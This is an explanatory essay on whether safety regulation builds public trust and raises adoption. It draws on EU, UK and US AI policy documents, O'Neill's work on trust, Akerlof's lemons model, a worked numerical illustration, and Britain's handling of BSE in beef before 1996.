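# Safety regulation justified as a way to build public trust and increase adoption

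## The argument that safety rules create trust and trust creates use

Governments make safety rules for food, medicines, vehicles and software chiefly to prevent harm. Many also defend the rules by arguing that people will use a product they believe is safe, so rules that protect the public also help the industries that must obey them. This is called the adoption argument, where adoption, or uptake, means how many people or organisations use the product.

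The argument is that a safety rule makes a product safer, or makes it look safer, and that people notice, trust the product more, and therefore use it more. Officials have reasoned this way about beef and genetically modified food, and now do so about artificial intelligence (AI). If any step in the argument fails, the rule may still prevent harm, but it will not increase use in the way its defenders promised.

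### How governments make the argument

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) states the argument plainly. The Commission, the European Union's executive, which proposes its laws, was then planning rules for AI. It had a "twin objective": to promote the uptake of AI and to address the risks of some of its uses. It called the future rules an "ecosystem of trust", which "should give citizens the confidence to take up AI applications". A clear European framework, it wrote, would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". The Commission cited no study to show that trust would speed up uptake, or to support its claim that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake".

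The White Paper also offered companies legal certainty, which is easy to confuse with public trust. A firm that knows what the law requires can invest more confidently even if customers trust its product no more than before. Clearer law, rather than greater trust, may therefore explain a rise in use after a new rule.

After leaving the EU, Britain chose looser rules, but ministers gave the same reason for acting. The summary of the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) states, "By building trust, we can accelerate the adoption of AI." In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, warned that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption". The document therefore used the aim of increasing adoption to justify both regulating and keeping regulation light.

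American officials have linked the same ideas in a different order. When the White House (2025) announced new policies on AI in federal agencies, one memorandum was titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, spoke of "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI". In his phrase, trust follows from use. One line in a press release is weak evidence that officials hold this theory, but the idea is reasonable, because people often come to trust a thing by using it without mishap. If so, trust and use can rise together even where safety rules have had no effect.

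People whose main concern is safety also make this argument. In its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, supported the ecosystem of trust partly on the ground that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust the industry depends on. Such writers use the argument to show industry that strict rules are in its own interest.

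### Trust, trustworthiness and the other terms

When a parent decides whether to put a child on a school minibus, trust is the parent's willingness to depend on the bus and its driver even though the child could be hurt if either fails. Trustworthiness depends on the qualities of the bus and driver, such as sound brakes and competent driving, regardless of how parents feel. A parent can therefore distrust a safe bus or trust a dangerous one.

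Seat belts and brake tests make the journey less dangerous, but some risk remains. Calling that risk acceptable means judging that children may run it to get to school. An engineer can estimate the risk, but whether it is small enough also depends on what people value and who has the standing to decide. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) make this point about AI in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, arguing that a legal test of acceptable risk expresses how much risk a society is prepared to bear, so regulators and the people affected should have a say in it.

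Stringency is how much a rule demands, how widely it applies, how soon it takes effect, and how firmly officials enforce it. For example, a council might require brake tests every month or every two years, for all buses or only new ones, starting next week or in five years. It might let its inspector take a bus off the road or only write a letter.

Suppose someone reports a weakness in the bolts that hold the bus seats to the floor, and nobody has tested them yet. If the council takes the buses off the road at once, it acts with precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before scientists have established whether the harm is real or how large it is. When the council decides, it cannot know whether it will save lives or leave children without a bus for a month because of a false alarm.

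The same bus illustrates the adoption argument. The council orders a yearly brake test, and the garage puts a sticker in the windscreen. Parents see the sticker and worry less, so more of them sign their children up.

### Onora O'Neill on well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, a member of the House of Lords, has argued for two decades that public debate about trust starts from the wrong aim. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she told her audience that she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach small children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. People ordinarily trust a particular person to do a particular thing, but opinion polls ask whether they trust "teachers" or "politicians", and so average out the good sense behind these judgements. O'Neill concluded that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The savers who gave their money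 to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had plenty of trust. In her view, people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, which requires asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

O'Neill's objection challenges the adoption argument's measure of success, which is how many people use something. A parent who rightly keeps a child off a bus with bad brakes is a loss by that measure but a success by O'Neill's. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture to auditors, O'Neill said that trust has value for the person who gives it only if it is well placed, while misplaced trust can be very useful to somebody who means to deceive. The legal scholar Orly Lobel made a similar point about AI policy in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust* (2023), which asked regulators to aim for "the right amount" of trust and the correct kind of it.

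O'Neill's standard can also support a government that wants more use. Her example of misplaced mistrust is the MMR vaccine. Parents who wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles exposed their own and other people's children to the disease. Greater trust in the vaccine would have been better placed, and an official who worked to raise uptake would have served the public well. The dispute therefore depends on whether the product is safe, and the adoption argument is most doubtful when nobody knows.

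O'Neill also argues that an institution cannot rebuild trust directly, because other people give it. The institution can only be trustworthy and provide evidence of this that ordinary people can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop risks a loss if customers are unhappy, which gives them good reason to believe its promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may be unable to decide to trust without some evidence that the other party deserves it. A campaign that asks for trust without offering evidence may therefore be asking for something people cannot do.

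### How each link can fail

A strict rule can add little safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give an example from European medical device regulation. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard that let makers weigh cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk, and the revised standard told them to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a maker could stop. One consultancy advised clients who wanted to consider cost to do so in a separate document. The episode shows firms hiding a judgement that a regulator would have done better to see, though it does not prove that devices became more dangerous. O'Neill describes a simpler failure, in which following the rules takes time away from safety. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

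A good rule can also go unnoticed, or even lower trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that law can enforce trustworthiness through contracts, audits and penalties, but that trust rises only if people recognise the improvement. They cite Britain's annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, which were an attempt at openness but seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. A group that officials have treated unfairly in the past may also have good reason to discount official assurances that others accept.

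Hospital consent forms show how well-meant accountability rules can undermine trust. The forms exist to hold doctors to account, and O'Neill thinks most of the doctors who use them are probably trustworthy. But patients cannot understand the forms, so the procedure makes doctors pretend to explain, when a simpler, honest account would have earned more trust. She also observes that two or three decades of growing audit and regulation in Britain coincided with a fall in trust, as measured by polls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in her later talk on rebuilding trust she found little sign in the polls of any general fall. People had mistrusted politicians and journalists twenty years earlier and still did, and they still trusted judges and nurses.

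Trust in the regulator matters as well as trust in the product. Laux and colleagues report that people who trust the institutions in charge of a risk also tend to find the risk acceptable, but researchers disagree about which causes which. If trust in the regulator makes people accept the risk, a new rule can reassure only those who already trust the regulator. If instead people who like a technology for other reasons both accept its risks and speak well of its regulator, a new rule may change very little. Regulation is also only one of several influences on trust. Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating for trust*, listed 16 factors that affect trust in AI and other automation and concluded that law can shift some far more than others. Limits on the tasks that AI may perform are likely to affect trust, while measures to make users aware of their own over-reliance on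 machines have less effect.

A weak rule may reassure people who ought to stay wary. The sticker in the minibus window has the same effect on parents whether the garage tested the brakes for an hour or glanced at the wheels. European law requires a "CE" mark on many goods, from toys to machinery, and *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) treats the mark on high-risk AI systems as a mental shortcut that lets people rely on a check they cannot make themselves. This is useful because hardly anybody can inspect a bus or a computer program, but it also means that people trust the mark itself, which is only as reliable as the check behind it. O'Neill thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

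Finally, people's use of a product does not always match their trust in it. O'Neill (2002) pointed out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that most people in Britain drink tap water, eat supermarket food and take medicines from companies that they tell pollsters they distrust. She argued that people who pass up an available alternative, such as bottled water or organic food, probably trust more than they admit, but that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Public services often leave people without an alternative. A citizen whose tax office begins to use AI, for example, cannot switch to another. People can also trust a product but not use it because they have no need for it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports similar levels of trust in the two countries but quite different levels of use,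 which is hard to explain if trust is the main driver of use.

### The questions for the cases

Testing whether regulation restores trust requires a record of what people thought and did before and after a rule, and some way to separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found popular demand for rules in seven countries. That demand does not settle whether regulation restores trust, since people can want a rule and still distrust the product.

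The evidence is especially hard to interpret for food, because people buy most of it out of habit. In *Trust and Food*, a paper for a European research project on six countries, Salvatore and Sassatelli (2004) distinguish confidence, which people take for granted, from trust, an active choice they make once confidence has broken down. A shopper who never thought about mince before a scandal and buys it warily afterwards has moved from confidence to trust, though the sales figures look the same. Salvatore and Sassatelli also did not find that countries with worse food scandals had less trust. So when trust falls after a scandal or recovers after a reform, the order of events is not enough to explain the change.

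The adoption argument changes how strict a rule is if the same government would have written a stricter or laxer one had it cared only about safety. An official who wants a product to sell has a reason to prevent accidents, which frighten customers, and a reason to spare producers cost and delay. If the size of the danger is known, outsiders can at least measure the rule against it, but if it is unknown, an official can defend a lax rule as proportionate or a strict one as prudent, and neither critics nor supporters can prove which view is right until later.

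BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle. People who ate infected beef could contract variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a human brain disease that is also fatal. For years, British officials had to decide how strictly to regulate beef and what to tell shoppers without knowing whether BSE could pass to people.

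## When an adoption goal makes rules stricter and when it makes them weaker

An official who cares only about sales can still have good reason to regulate strictly. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones may refuse both, and a rule that keeps the bad ones off the market can bring those buyers back. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account of this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

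### How hidden quality can empty a market

In Akerlof's example, used-car owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see the quality and buyers had enough money, owners could sell every car.

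Buyers can see only the price, so they guess the average quality of the cars for sale. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average quality is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which a buyer values at only three-quarters of *p*, so no cars sell. Akerlof thought this lost trade, rather than the money that cheated buyers lose, was the main cost of dishonesty.

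Akerlof's example has no inspector, but suppose it had one whom everybody believes, and who bans every car with a quality below two-thirds. This removes the worst third. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners will sell, and the average quality of their cars is four-thirds, which a buyer values at exactly 2. Two-thirds of all cars now sell, where none did before. A weaker or stricter ban produces fewer sales. A third of all cars sell if the inspector bars only those below one-third, and half sell if the inspector bars everything below 1. Buyers in the example judge average quality correctly, and the ban below two-thirds also gives buyers and sellers the greatest combined gain.

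Governments have used inspection to sell goods in this way. Akerlof quoted a newspaper report that quality control under a 1963 Indian law covered about 85 per cent of the country's exports. He also listed private remedies, including guarantees, brand names and chains of hotels or restaurants. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can buy less from the firm later, but they first have to find out that the product was bad.

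The market for farm supplies in Uganda looks much like Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers can't easily judge quality. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues bought fertiliser and hybrid maize seed in local markets and tested them. The fertiliser lacked 30 per cent of its nutrient, and they estimated that less than half of the seed sold as hybrid was authentic. Farmers used little of either. If the products are this poor, the farmers' caution is sensible, and an official who wants them to buy more should start by policing quality.

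### How an approval rule can create confidence

Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, but the maker of a new drug often does not know how good it is until somebody tests it. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff modeled this situation, with a regulator that can keep a product off the market, in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (2010). They had set out the mathematics in a working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009).

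The model has one firm and one regulator. Neither is sure how good the firm's product is, but the firm has the better estimate. The firm can pay for up to two trials, and the regulator sees the results. The firm can then apply for approval or give up. The regulator approves a product only if its expected quality meets a standard, and no untested product meets it. The firm gains from selling a product of any quality, so without a regulator it would sell the product without running trials.

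A hypothetical example shows how the standard forces the firm to run trials. Suppose the evidence so far is 4 successes in 10 for a strong product and 3 in 10 for a weak one, and the regulator requires an expected success rate of 41 per cent. Neither product qualifies. One successful trial raises the strong product to 5 in 11, or 45 per cent, but the weak one only to 4 in 11, or 36 per cent. The weak product needs two successes to reach 5 in 12, just under 42 per cent. Only the firm knows which kind it has, so the regulator rejects some of the doubtful applications, which discourages firms with weak products from applying. The regulator still approves some weak products and rejects some strong ones.

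In the second half of the model, consumers use one product at a time, learn about it from experience, and switch when another looks better. Because of the trials, they know more about an approved product before they try it, so they move to a better one sooner. In the model, this raises use even if approval does little or nothing to improve quality. The earliest evidence matters most, so a small amount of testing can have a large effect.

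Reducing uncertainty about a product may not increase its use. Uncertainty can also make a product attractive to try, since a consumer can keep using it if it turns out well and stop if it doesn't. Carpenter and colleagues assume that consumers lose something when they stop using a product, which makes them warier of the unknown. As evidence, they cite the economist Marc Law, who found that American states' food laws were associated with higher consumption of the foods they covered. Those laws did not require approval before sale, so the finding is only a loose test of the theory.

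The model also assumes that consumers see the trial results and trust the process. If consumers think the regulator "is being duped, is colluding with the Firm" or is careless, they don't gain the extra confidence, though the regulator may still keep some bad products out. Carpenter and colleagues leave out most of the costs of an approval system, and they say their model alone does not justify creating one. Others have proposed approval rules for new fields, as *Certified Safe* (2024) does for the most advanced AI models.

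The model also omits sudden, dangerous failures, which the paper calls "exploding toasters", and consumers who misjudge danger. These two omissions matter more for the adoption argument. Carpenter and colleagues concede that people who unknowingly rely on biased information will switch products more readily, but not necessarily to ones that are good for them.

### An illustration with 100 people

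This invented example illustrates what happens when people misjudge danger. A product is available to 100 people, and its benefit to them ranges evenly from 0 to 10. The government can choose no rule, a light rule or a strict rule, which add 0, 1 and 3 to the cost of using the product. People use it if their benefit exceeds that cost plus the harm they expect from it. The total net benefit is the sum of all users' benefits minus their costs and the actual harm to them.

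| Case | Rule | Cost | True harm | Perceived harm | Users | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) People judge the harm correctly | None | 0 | 6 | 6 | 40 | 80 |
| | Light | 1 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 125 |
| | Strict | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| (b) People underrate the harm | None | 0 | 6 | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| | Light | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 85 | 64 |
| | Strict | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 65 | 179 |
| (c) People exaggerate the harm | None | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 40 | 300 |
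| | Light | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 50 | 305 |
| | Strict | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 60 | 222 |

With no rule and correct beliefs, for example, the product attracts the 40 people whose benefit is above 6. Their average benefit is 8 and the harm is 6, so they gain 2 each on average, or 80 in total. The strict rule costs each user 3 but removes 5 units of harm, which brings in 20 more people and more than doubles the total gain. An official would choose the strict rule whether the only goal was to raise use or to improve people's welfare.

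A short formula explains why the two goals agree in this case and not in the others. If there are *U* users, the least keen expects to gain nothing and the keenest expects to gain *U*/10, so the average user expects to gain *U*/20 and all of them together expect *U*²/20. What they really gain is

total net benefit = *U*²/20 + *U* × (perceived harm − true harm).

Anything that increases use increases the total when people judge the harm correctly, because the second term is then zero. If they misjudge the harm, the second term can outweigh the first.

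When people underrate the harm, the light rule attracts 85 users and the strict rule only 65. The strict rule removes another 3 units of harm, but people hadn't noticed that harm, so they see only the higher cost. An official who maximises use would pick the light rule, which gives a total net benefit of 64, compared with 179 under the strict rule. With no rule, 80 people use the product, but the total net benefit is zero because the losses of half of them exactly cancel the gains of the other half.

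When people exaggerate the harm, the strict rule again attracts the most users, 60, but it gives the lowest total net benefit because it costs each user 3 and prevents only 0.2 of real harm. The light rule costs each user 1 and prevents only 0.1 of harm, but it does slightly better than no rule because it reassures ten more people who would otherwise have avoided a product that benefits them.

### Why people underrate some harms

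In Akerlof's account, a customer can punish a bad brand because the car breaks down soon after the sale. A customer who falls ill fifteen years after a purchase may never connect the two, and the firm's sales will not fall in the meantime. If scientists have not yet established that the harm exists, there is no risk figure to put on a label, and a minister can truthfully say that nobody has proved any danger. Many people will take that to mean the product is safe, especially if they have used it all their lives.

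Harm to third parties has the same effect even when buyers are well informed. Suppose the harm is 6, 4 or 1, depending on the rule, but the user suffers only 2, 0.5 or 0.5 of it and the neighbours suffer the rest. The figures for users and total net benefit are then the same as in the case where people underrate the harm. Better information would not change them, because users already know about the harm and much of it falls on other people.

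Instead of setting a safety standard, the law can make firms pay for the damage their products cause. *Controlling Product Risks when Consumers are Heterogeneously Overconfident* (2014) compares such liability with minimum quality standards when buyers underestimate their own risk to different degrees. If a firm had to compensate every victim in full, it would add the expected harm to its price. Buyers would then face the true cost whatever they believed, and the illustration would give the same results as if they judged the harm correctly. But a victim has to show which product caused the injury, which is hardest for the uncertain and delayed harms that buyers overlook.

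### Why people exaggerate others

Some dangers frighten people more than their size warrants. They tend to be unfamiliar, outside the individual's control, and linked to a dreaded disease such as cancer. *The Psychology of Risk* (2010) describes research on "risk as feelings", which holds that people judge danger partly by their emotional response to it. It also stresses that trust affects how large a risk seems. An uncertain hazard can therefore frighten people or escape their notice, depending largely on whether the product is a familiar food or a new technology.

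Distrust alone can make a hazard seem more harmful. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about a government agency and a local hazard. In two of their three experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. The readers did not have to live near the hazard, so real residents might react more strongly or pay more attention to the facts.

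People can underrate a substance's risk in one setting and dread it in another. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from rocks and soil. *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy*, an Alicia Patterson Foundation article, reported that many people in New Jersey ignored official warnings about radon in their own homes. When the state planned to dilute radon-emitting soil from an old paint factory and dump it in a quarry, residents threatened civil disobedience and stopped the plan. Officials who set rules to match public feeling would have been strict about the quarry and lax about the basements.

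The economist Paul Portney invented a purer example in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). The 1,000 adults of a town believe that a natural substance in their drinking water causes cancer, and each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. Ten of the world's best risk assessors find no sign that it causes cancer. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all officials and remain frightened. Portney asked his readers whether a treatment plant would bring benefits of $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between. He then asked whether they would make a company pay $1 million a year in damages if it had put the substance there.

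Portney's director has reason to build the plant even if he gives no weight to the residents' fear itself. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, showed that a director who goes entirely by the residents' beliefs would build it, and that one who goes entirely by his own might also build it, because he has to allow for how people respond. People who wrongly fear their tap water may stop drinking it and lose a real benefit. The light rule does better than no rule in the illustration for the same reason. The argument supports spending a little on reassurance, but not the strict rule that an official who counted only users would choose.

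Correcting the false belief would do far more good than either rule, if it were possible. If the 100 people in the illustration knew that the true harm was 0.5, 95 of them would use the product with no rule, and the total net benefit would be 451. Fertiliser sellers in Tanzania may face a similar false belief. *Misperceived quality* reports tests which found that fertiliser in one important farming region met industry standards. Farmers there believed it was adulterated and would pay less for it, but they were willing to pay more if someone verified the quality. An independent test might therefore raise sales there without a stricter standard. In Uganda, where Bold and colleagues found that the fertiliser really was poor, a test would confirm farmers' suspicions. An official could not tell from sales figures alone which of these two problems he faced.

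### Whether a patient regulator would avoid the mistake

Supporters of the adoption argument have a good reply to the case in which people underrate the harm. Some of the light rule's 85 users will leave once the harm becomes known, so a regulator who looks far enough ahead will subtract those later losses from the early gains. On this view, a patient regulator would reject the light rule and protect people to keep them as users.

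The reply is stronger if trust is easier to destroy than to create, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). He blamed conflicts over risk on social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than on public ignorance. His evidence came from nuclear power, where bad news lowered people's reported trust much more than good news raised it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events had the greater effect.

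Other researchers think the pattern is less general. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which people's judgements of the managers depended on their existing trust as well as on the news. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* reviews the dispute. According to several of the critics of Slovic it describes, trust based on shared values tends to survive bad news, while confidence based on performance breaks when performance fails. A safety rule mostly offers evidence of performance, so Slovic's pattern probably applies to the trust that a rule creates. A regulator whom the public already likes for other reasons may lose less trust after a mistake, and so has less to fear from a lax rule.

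In the illustration, suppose the light rule is in force and the true harm is discovered after some years. If people only corrected their beliefs, they would put the harm at 4, and the number of users would fall from 85 to 50. If they also stopped believing the regulator, they might put it at 8, and only 10 users would remain. Assuming the strict rule would have kept its 65 users throughout, the light rule has 20 more users than the strict rule in each year before the discovery. In each year after it, the light rule has 15 fewer if people only correct their beliefs, or 55 fewer if trust collapses.

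The light rule therefore produces more use over a given period if the harm stays hidden for more than 43 per cent of that period when a correction follows, or 73 per cent when a collapse follows. A regulator looking 20 years ahead and expecting a collapse would choose the light rule only if the harm were likely to stay hidden for nearly 15 years. A minister who also expected a collapse but looked only five years ahead would choose it if the harm were likely to stay hidden for a little over three and a half years. A British government must face an election at least every five years, and many ministers change jobs sooner, so a disease that takes ten years to appear would come to light under a later minister.

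Trust falls when people hear about harm, so even a patient official can avoid a collapse either by preventing the harm or by keeping quiet about the evidence. Slovic's pattern strengthens both motives. It also makes precaution look risky, because a sudden strict rule is bad news too, and people may take it as proof that the product was dangerous all along. An official who doubts that the danger is real may then delay the rule for fear of starting a scare.

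If nobody ever connects the harm with the product, the 85 users never leave. An official who counted only users would then choose the light rule no matter how far ahead he looked.

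## British beef before 1996 under a ministry that promoted and protected

Until 2000, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for both promoting Britain's farming and food industries and protecting the public from hazards in their products. This dual mandate gave the same officials a reason to want high sales and a reason to restrict what people could buy. When a new disease appeared in British cattle in 1986, MAFF had to set the controls on beef while also keeping up demand for it.

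In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, the science policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that MAFF failed at both promotion and protection because the two conflicted. They rely heavily on internal papers and testimony from a later public inquiry, which judged the ministry less harshly.

### What MAFF did not know

Scientists at MAFF's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified BSE in November 1986. The disease closely resembled scrapie, a fatal brain disease long established in British sheep. The scientists soon found that cattle were catching BSE from their feed. Rendering plants turned slaughterhouse waste, including the remains of sheep and cattle, into protein meal, which feed makers mixed into feed for farm animals. Nobody had found evidence that people could catch a brain disease by eating sheep with scrapie. If BSE was only scrapie in a new host, beef was probably harmless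 too.

That was a reasonable guess, but MAFF could not confirm it. Its scientists did not know whether BSE had come from scrapie, and experiments had shown that nobody could predict which animals a strain of scrapie would infect once it had jumped to a new species. They did not know which parts of a sick cow carried the disease, or whether a small dose was safe. They had no test for live animals before they looked ill. Cleeland's *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* puts the incubation period at 30 months to eight years, so an infected cow could easily look healthy when it went to slaughter. In early 1988 a senior official in MAFF's animal health group told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, but "we cannot say there is no risk".

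Ministers could choose from a wide range of measures. Eradicating the disease would have meant killing almost every cow in Britain, because nearly all dairy herds had eaten the meal and most beef cattle came from dairy herds. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost of that at £12 billion to £15 billion. Keeping visibly sick animals out of food would have cost very little. Vets recorded about 1,200 cases in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and farmers sold most of those animals for human food. Compensating the farmers would have cost about £1.5 million. Better science alone could not have settled how far ministers should go, since the choice also depended on how much risk was acceptable and who should pay to reduce it.

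### Secrecy and delay

For the first 20 months MAFF introduced no controls. When the chief veterinary officer told his minister about the disease, he advised against restrictions. He feared publicity that might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and might persuade other countries to refuse British cattle. Staff at the Central Veterinary Laboratory worked under strict confidentiality from December 1986, and in the first half of 1987 MAFF restricted information even within its own veterinary service. *BSE Crisis and Food Safety Regulation* (Beck, Kewell and Asenova, 2007) reports that later that year MAFF told vets in a circular not to share information about BSE with universities or other researchers. Most doctors, scientists and ministers in other departments did not learn of the disease until early 1988.

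Officials also decided against making BSE notifiable, so people did not have to report every case. One official worried that requiring reports might suggest to the public that "we know something they don't", for instance that meat or milk was dangerous. As a result, MAFF had no reliable count of the sick cattle. An official who wants to protect sales has reason to avoid learning the size of a danger as well as to avoid announcing it, and MAFF had caused some of the uncertainty it later cited in its defence.

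By February 1988 the number of sick cattle was growing and journalists had noticed. Senior officials recommended that the government buy and destroy cattle with symptoms. They argued in private that otherwise people would hold the government responsible if BSE infected humans. John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, refused. His private secretary explained that MacGregor wanted to know what savings would pay for the scheme, and that he had publicly rejected a similar argument for compensation from sugar beet growers. MacGregor also thought the measure would make the export position "much worse, not better". Only this last reason concerned sales, and the refusal owed at least as much to public spending.

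The officials had thought further ahead than their minister, MacGregor, who left the ministry in 1989. Four more ministers held the post before the harm became known.

MacGregor's decision did lead MAFF to tell someone outside the ministry about BSE. Its officials advised that ministers would need the support of the government's chief medical officer to leave sick cattle in the food supply, so MAFF told him in March 1988, 17 months after the first cases. He insisted on an expert committee, which Sir Richard Southwood chaired. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee told MAFF to take sick cattle out of human and animal food and to compensate the farmers. MAFF made the disease notifiable the next day and began compulsory slaughter in August.

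### The feed ban and the offal ban

On the day of Southwood's first meeting, MAFF also announced a ban on feeding ruminant protein to ruminants, which include cattle and sheep. The ban took effect on 18 July. Cleeland reports that MAFF waited five weeks after passing the order to apply it so that feed companies could clear their stocks, and that many thousands more cattle caught the disease in the meantime.

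Farmers could still give the meal to pigs and poultry. Officials rejected a complete ban because these animals ate most of the meal, and the rendering industry would have lost its main market. Keith Meldrum, the new chief veterinary officer, admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could catch BSE. The exemption mainly harmed cattle, because for about six years their feed picked up traces of meal intended for other animals, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. MAFF's representatives maintained until 1994 that only large amounts of infected material could pass on the disease. Beck and colleagues say they had almost no evidence for this, and experiments later proved them wrong. Cleeland nevertheless judges the feed ban effective, and new cases fell after a peak of 37,280 in 1992.

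Southwood's committee did not recommend any general control on infected cattle that looked healthy. Without a test for infection, such a control would have had to cover all British cattle. Southwood explained in 1996 that a ban on all cattle brains had seemed "a no-goer", since MAFF already thought the committee's proposals "pretty revolutionary". The scientists had adjusted their advice to what they thought the ministry would accept, while ministers presented it to the public as purely scientific. The committee's report of February 1989 described cattle as a "dead-end host", meaning that they would not pass the disease on. Yet the committee also recommended keeping high-risk material out of baby food, which Beck and colleagues point out was inconsistent with that view.

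In November 1989 MAFF banned brains and certain other cattle offal from human food. Commercial pressure hastened the decision. A government adviser told officials in confidence that he had worked privately for the pet food industry and advised it to stop using cattle offal. The pet food and meat products industries then told MAFF that they would remove the offal themselves, and ministers did not want industry to upstage them. The companies presumably feared for their brands, like the sellers of good products in Akerlof's account of hidden quality. Their wish to keep customers led to a stricter rule than MAFF had planned.

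The same wish also limited the new rule. MAFF chose the tissues on the banned list because abattoirs could remove them easily and they were worth the least. No experiment had yet shown which cattle organs carried BSE, but scientists could make some guesses from related diseases in other animals. MAFF left out lymph nodes and the nerves running through the carcass, which were almost certainly highly infectious, because abattoirs had no practicable way to remove them. It also left out liver, which probably carried a lower level of infection and which butchers could sell for a good price. It exempted calves under six months old because abattoirs did not normally split their carcasses and removing the spinal cords would have cost money. That exemption made sense only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves, and scientists already knew that ewes passed scrapie to their lambs.

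Consultation with industry delayed the ban by nearly a year, according to Cleeland. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

### "Perfectly safe"

On 10 May 1990 scientists confirmed that a domestic cat had a brain disease in the same family as BSE. Cats do not catch scrapie, so the case weakened the theory that BSE was a harmless form of it. That month the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a permanent expert panel the government had just set up, warned policy-makers that scientists knew too little to rule out a danger to people, and that insisting on zero risk would be wrong.

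On 7 June John Gummer, the agriculture minister, assured the House of Commons that clear scientific evidence showed British beef to be "perfectly safe". SEAC had not called beef dangerous, and Gummer could truthfully have said that scientists had found no sign of harm to people but thought a small risk possible. Instead he presented the lack of evidence of harm as evidence that beef was safe.

SEAC's written advice also became more reassuring as officials worked on it. A 1990 draft for the chief medical officer included a warning that some offal still on sale had occasionally shown low levels of infection, and a statement that no scientist could absolutely guarantee that British beef was safe. Officials in the health department and MAFF suggested changes, and a MAFF official then assured ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had gone.

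On the rare occasions when ministers conceded that BSE might be harmful, they said the offal ban kept all potentially contaminated material out of food. Their own scientists and advisers had made sure they knew that the ban only reduced the amount. Ministers used a real safety rule to claim more safety than it provided, and people who relied on that claim could not check it.

### How reassurance blocked further precautions

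Van Zwanenberg and Millstone explain how such claims weakened later policy. Once a minister has told people that beef is perfectly safe, any new control suggests that he was wrong and leads people to ask why he has stopped there. A ban on spinal cord, for example, would raise questions about nerves and lymph nodes, which abattoirs cannot remove. Since no partial measure could reduce the risk to zero, a ministry that promised complete safety could consistently defend only the existing controls or the slaughter of the whole herd. MAFF defended the existing controls, which gave its officials a reason to reject further measures even when these were cheap and useful.

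Mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from bones after butchers have removed the main cuts, could contain scraps of highly infectious nerve tissue. MAFF officials recognised this danger at a meeting in September 1989, two months before the offal ban. According to the minutes, they worried that they might easily have to concede that tissues missing from the proposed list of banned offal were also dangerous, and they "agreed not to raise it". The government did not announce a restriction on this meat until November 1995.

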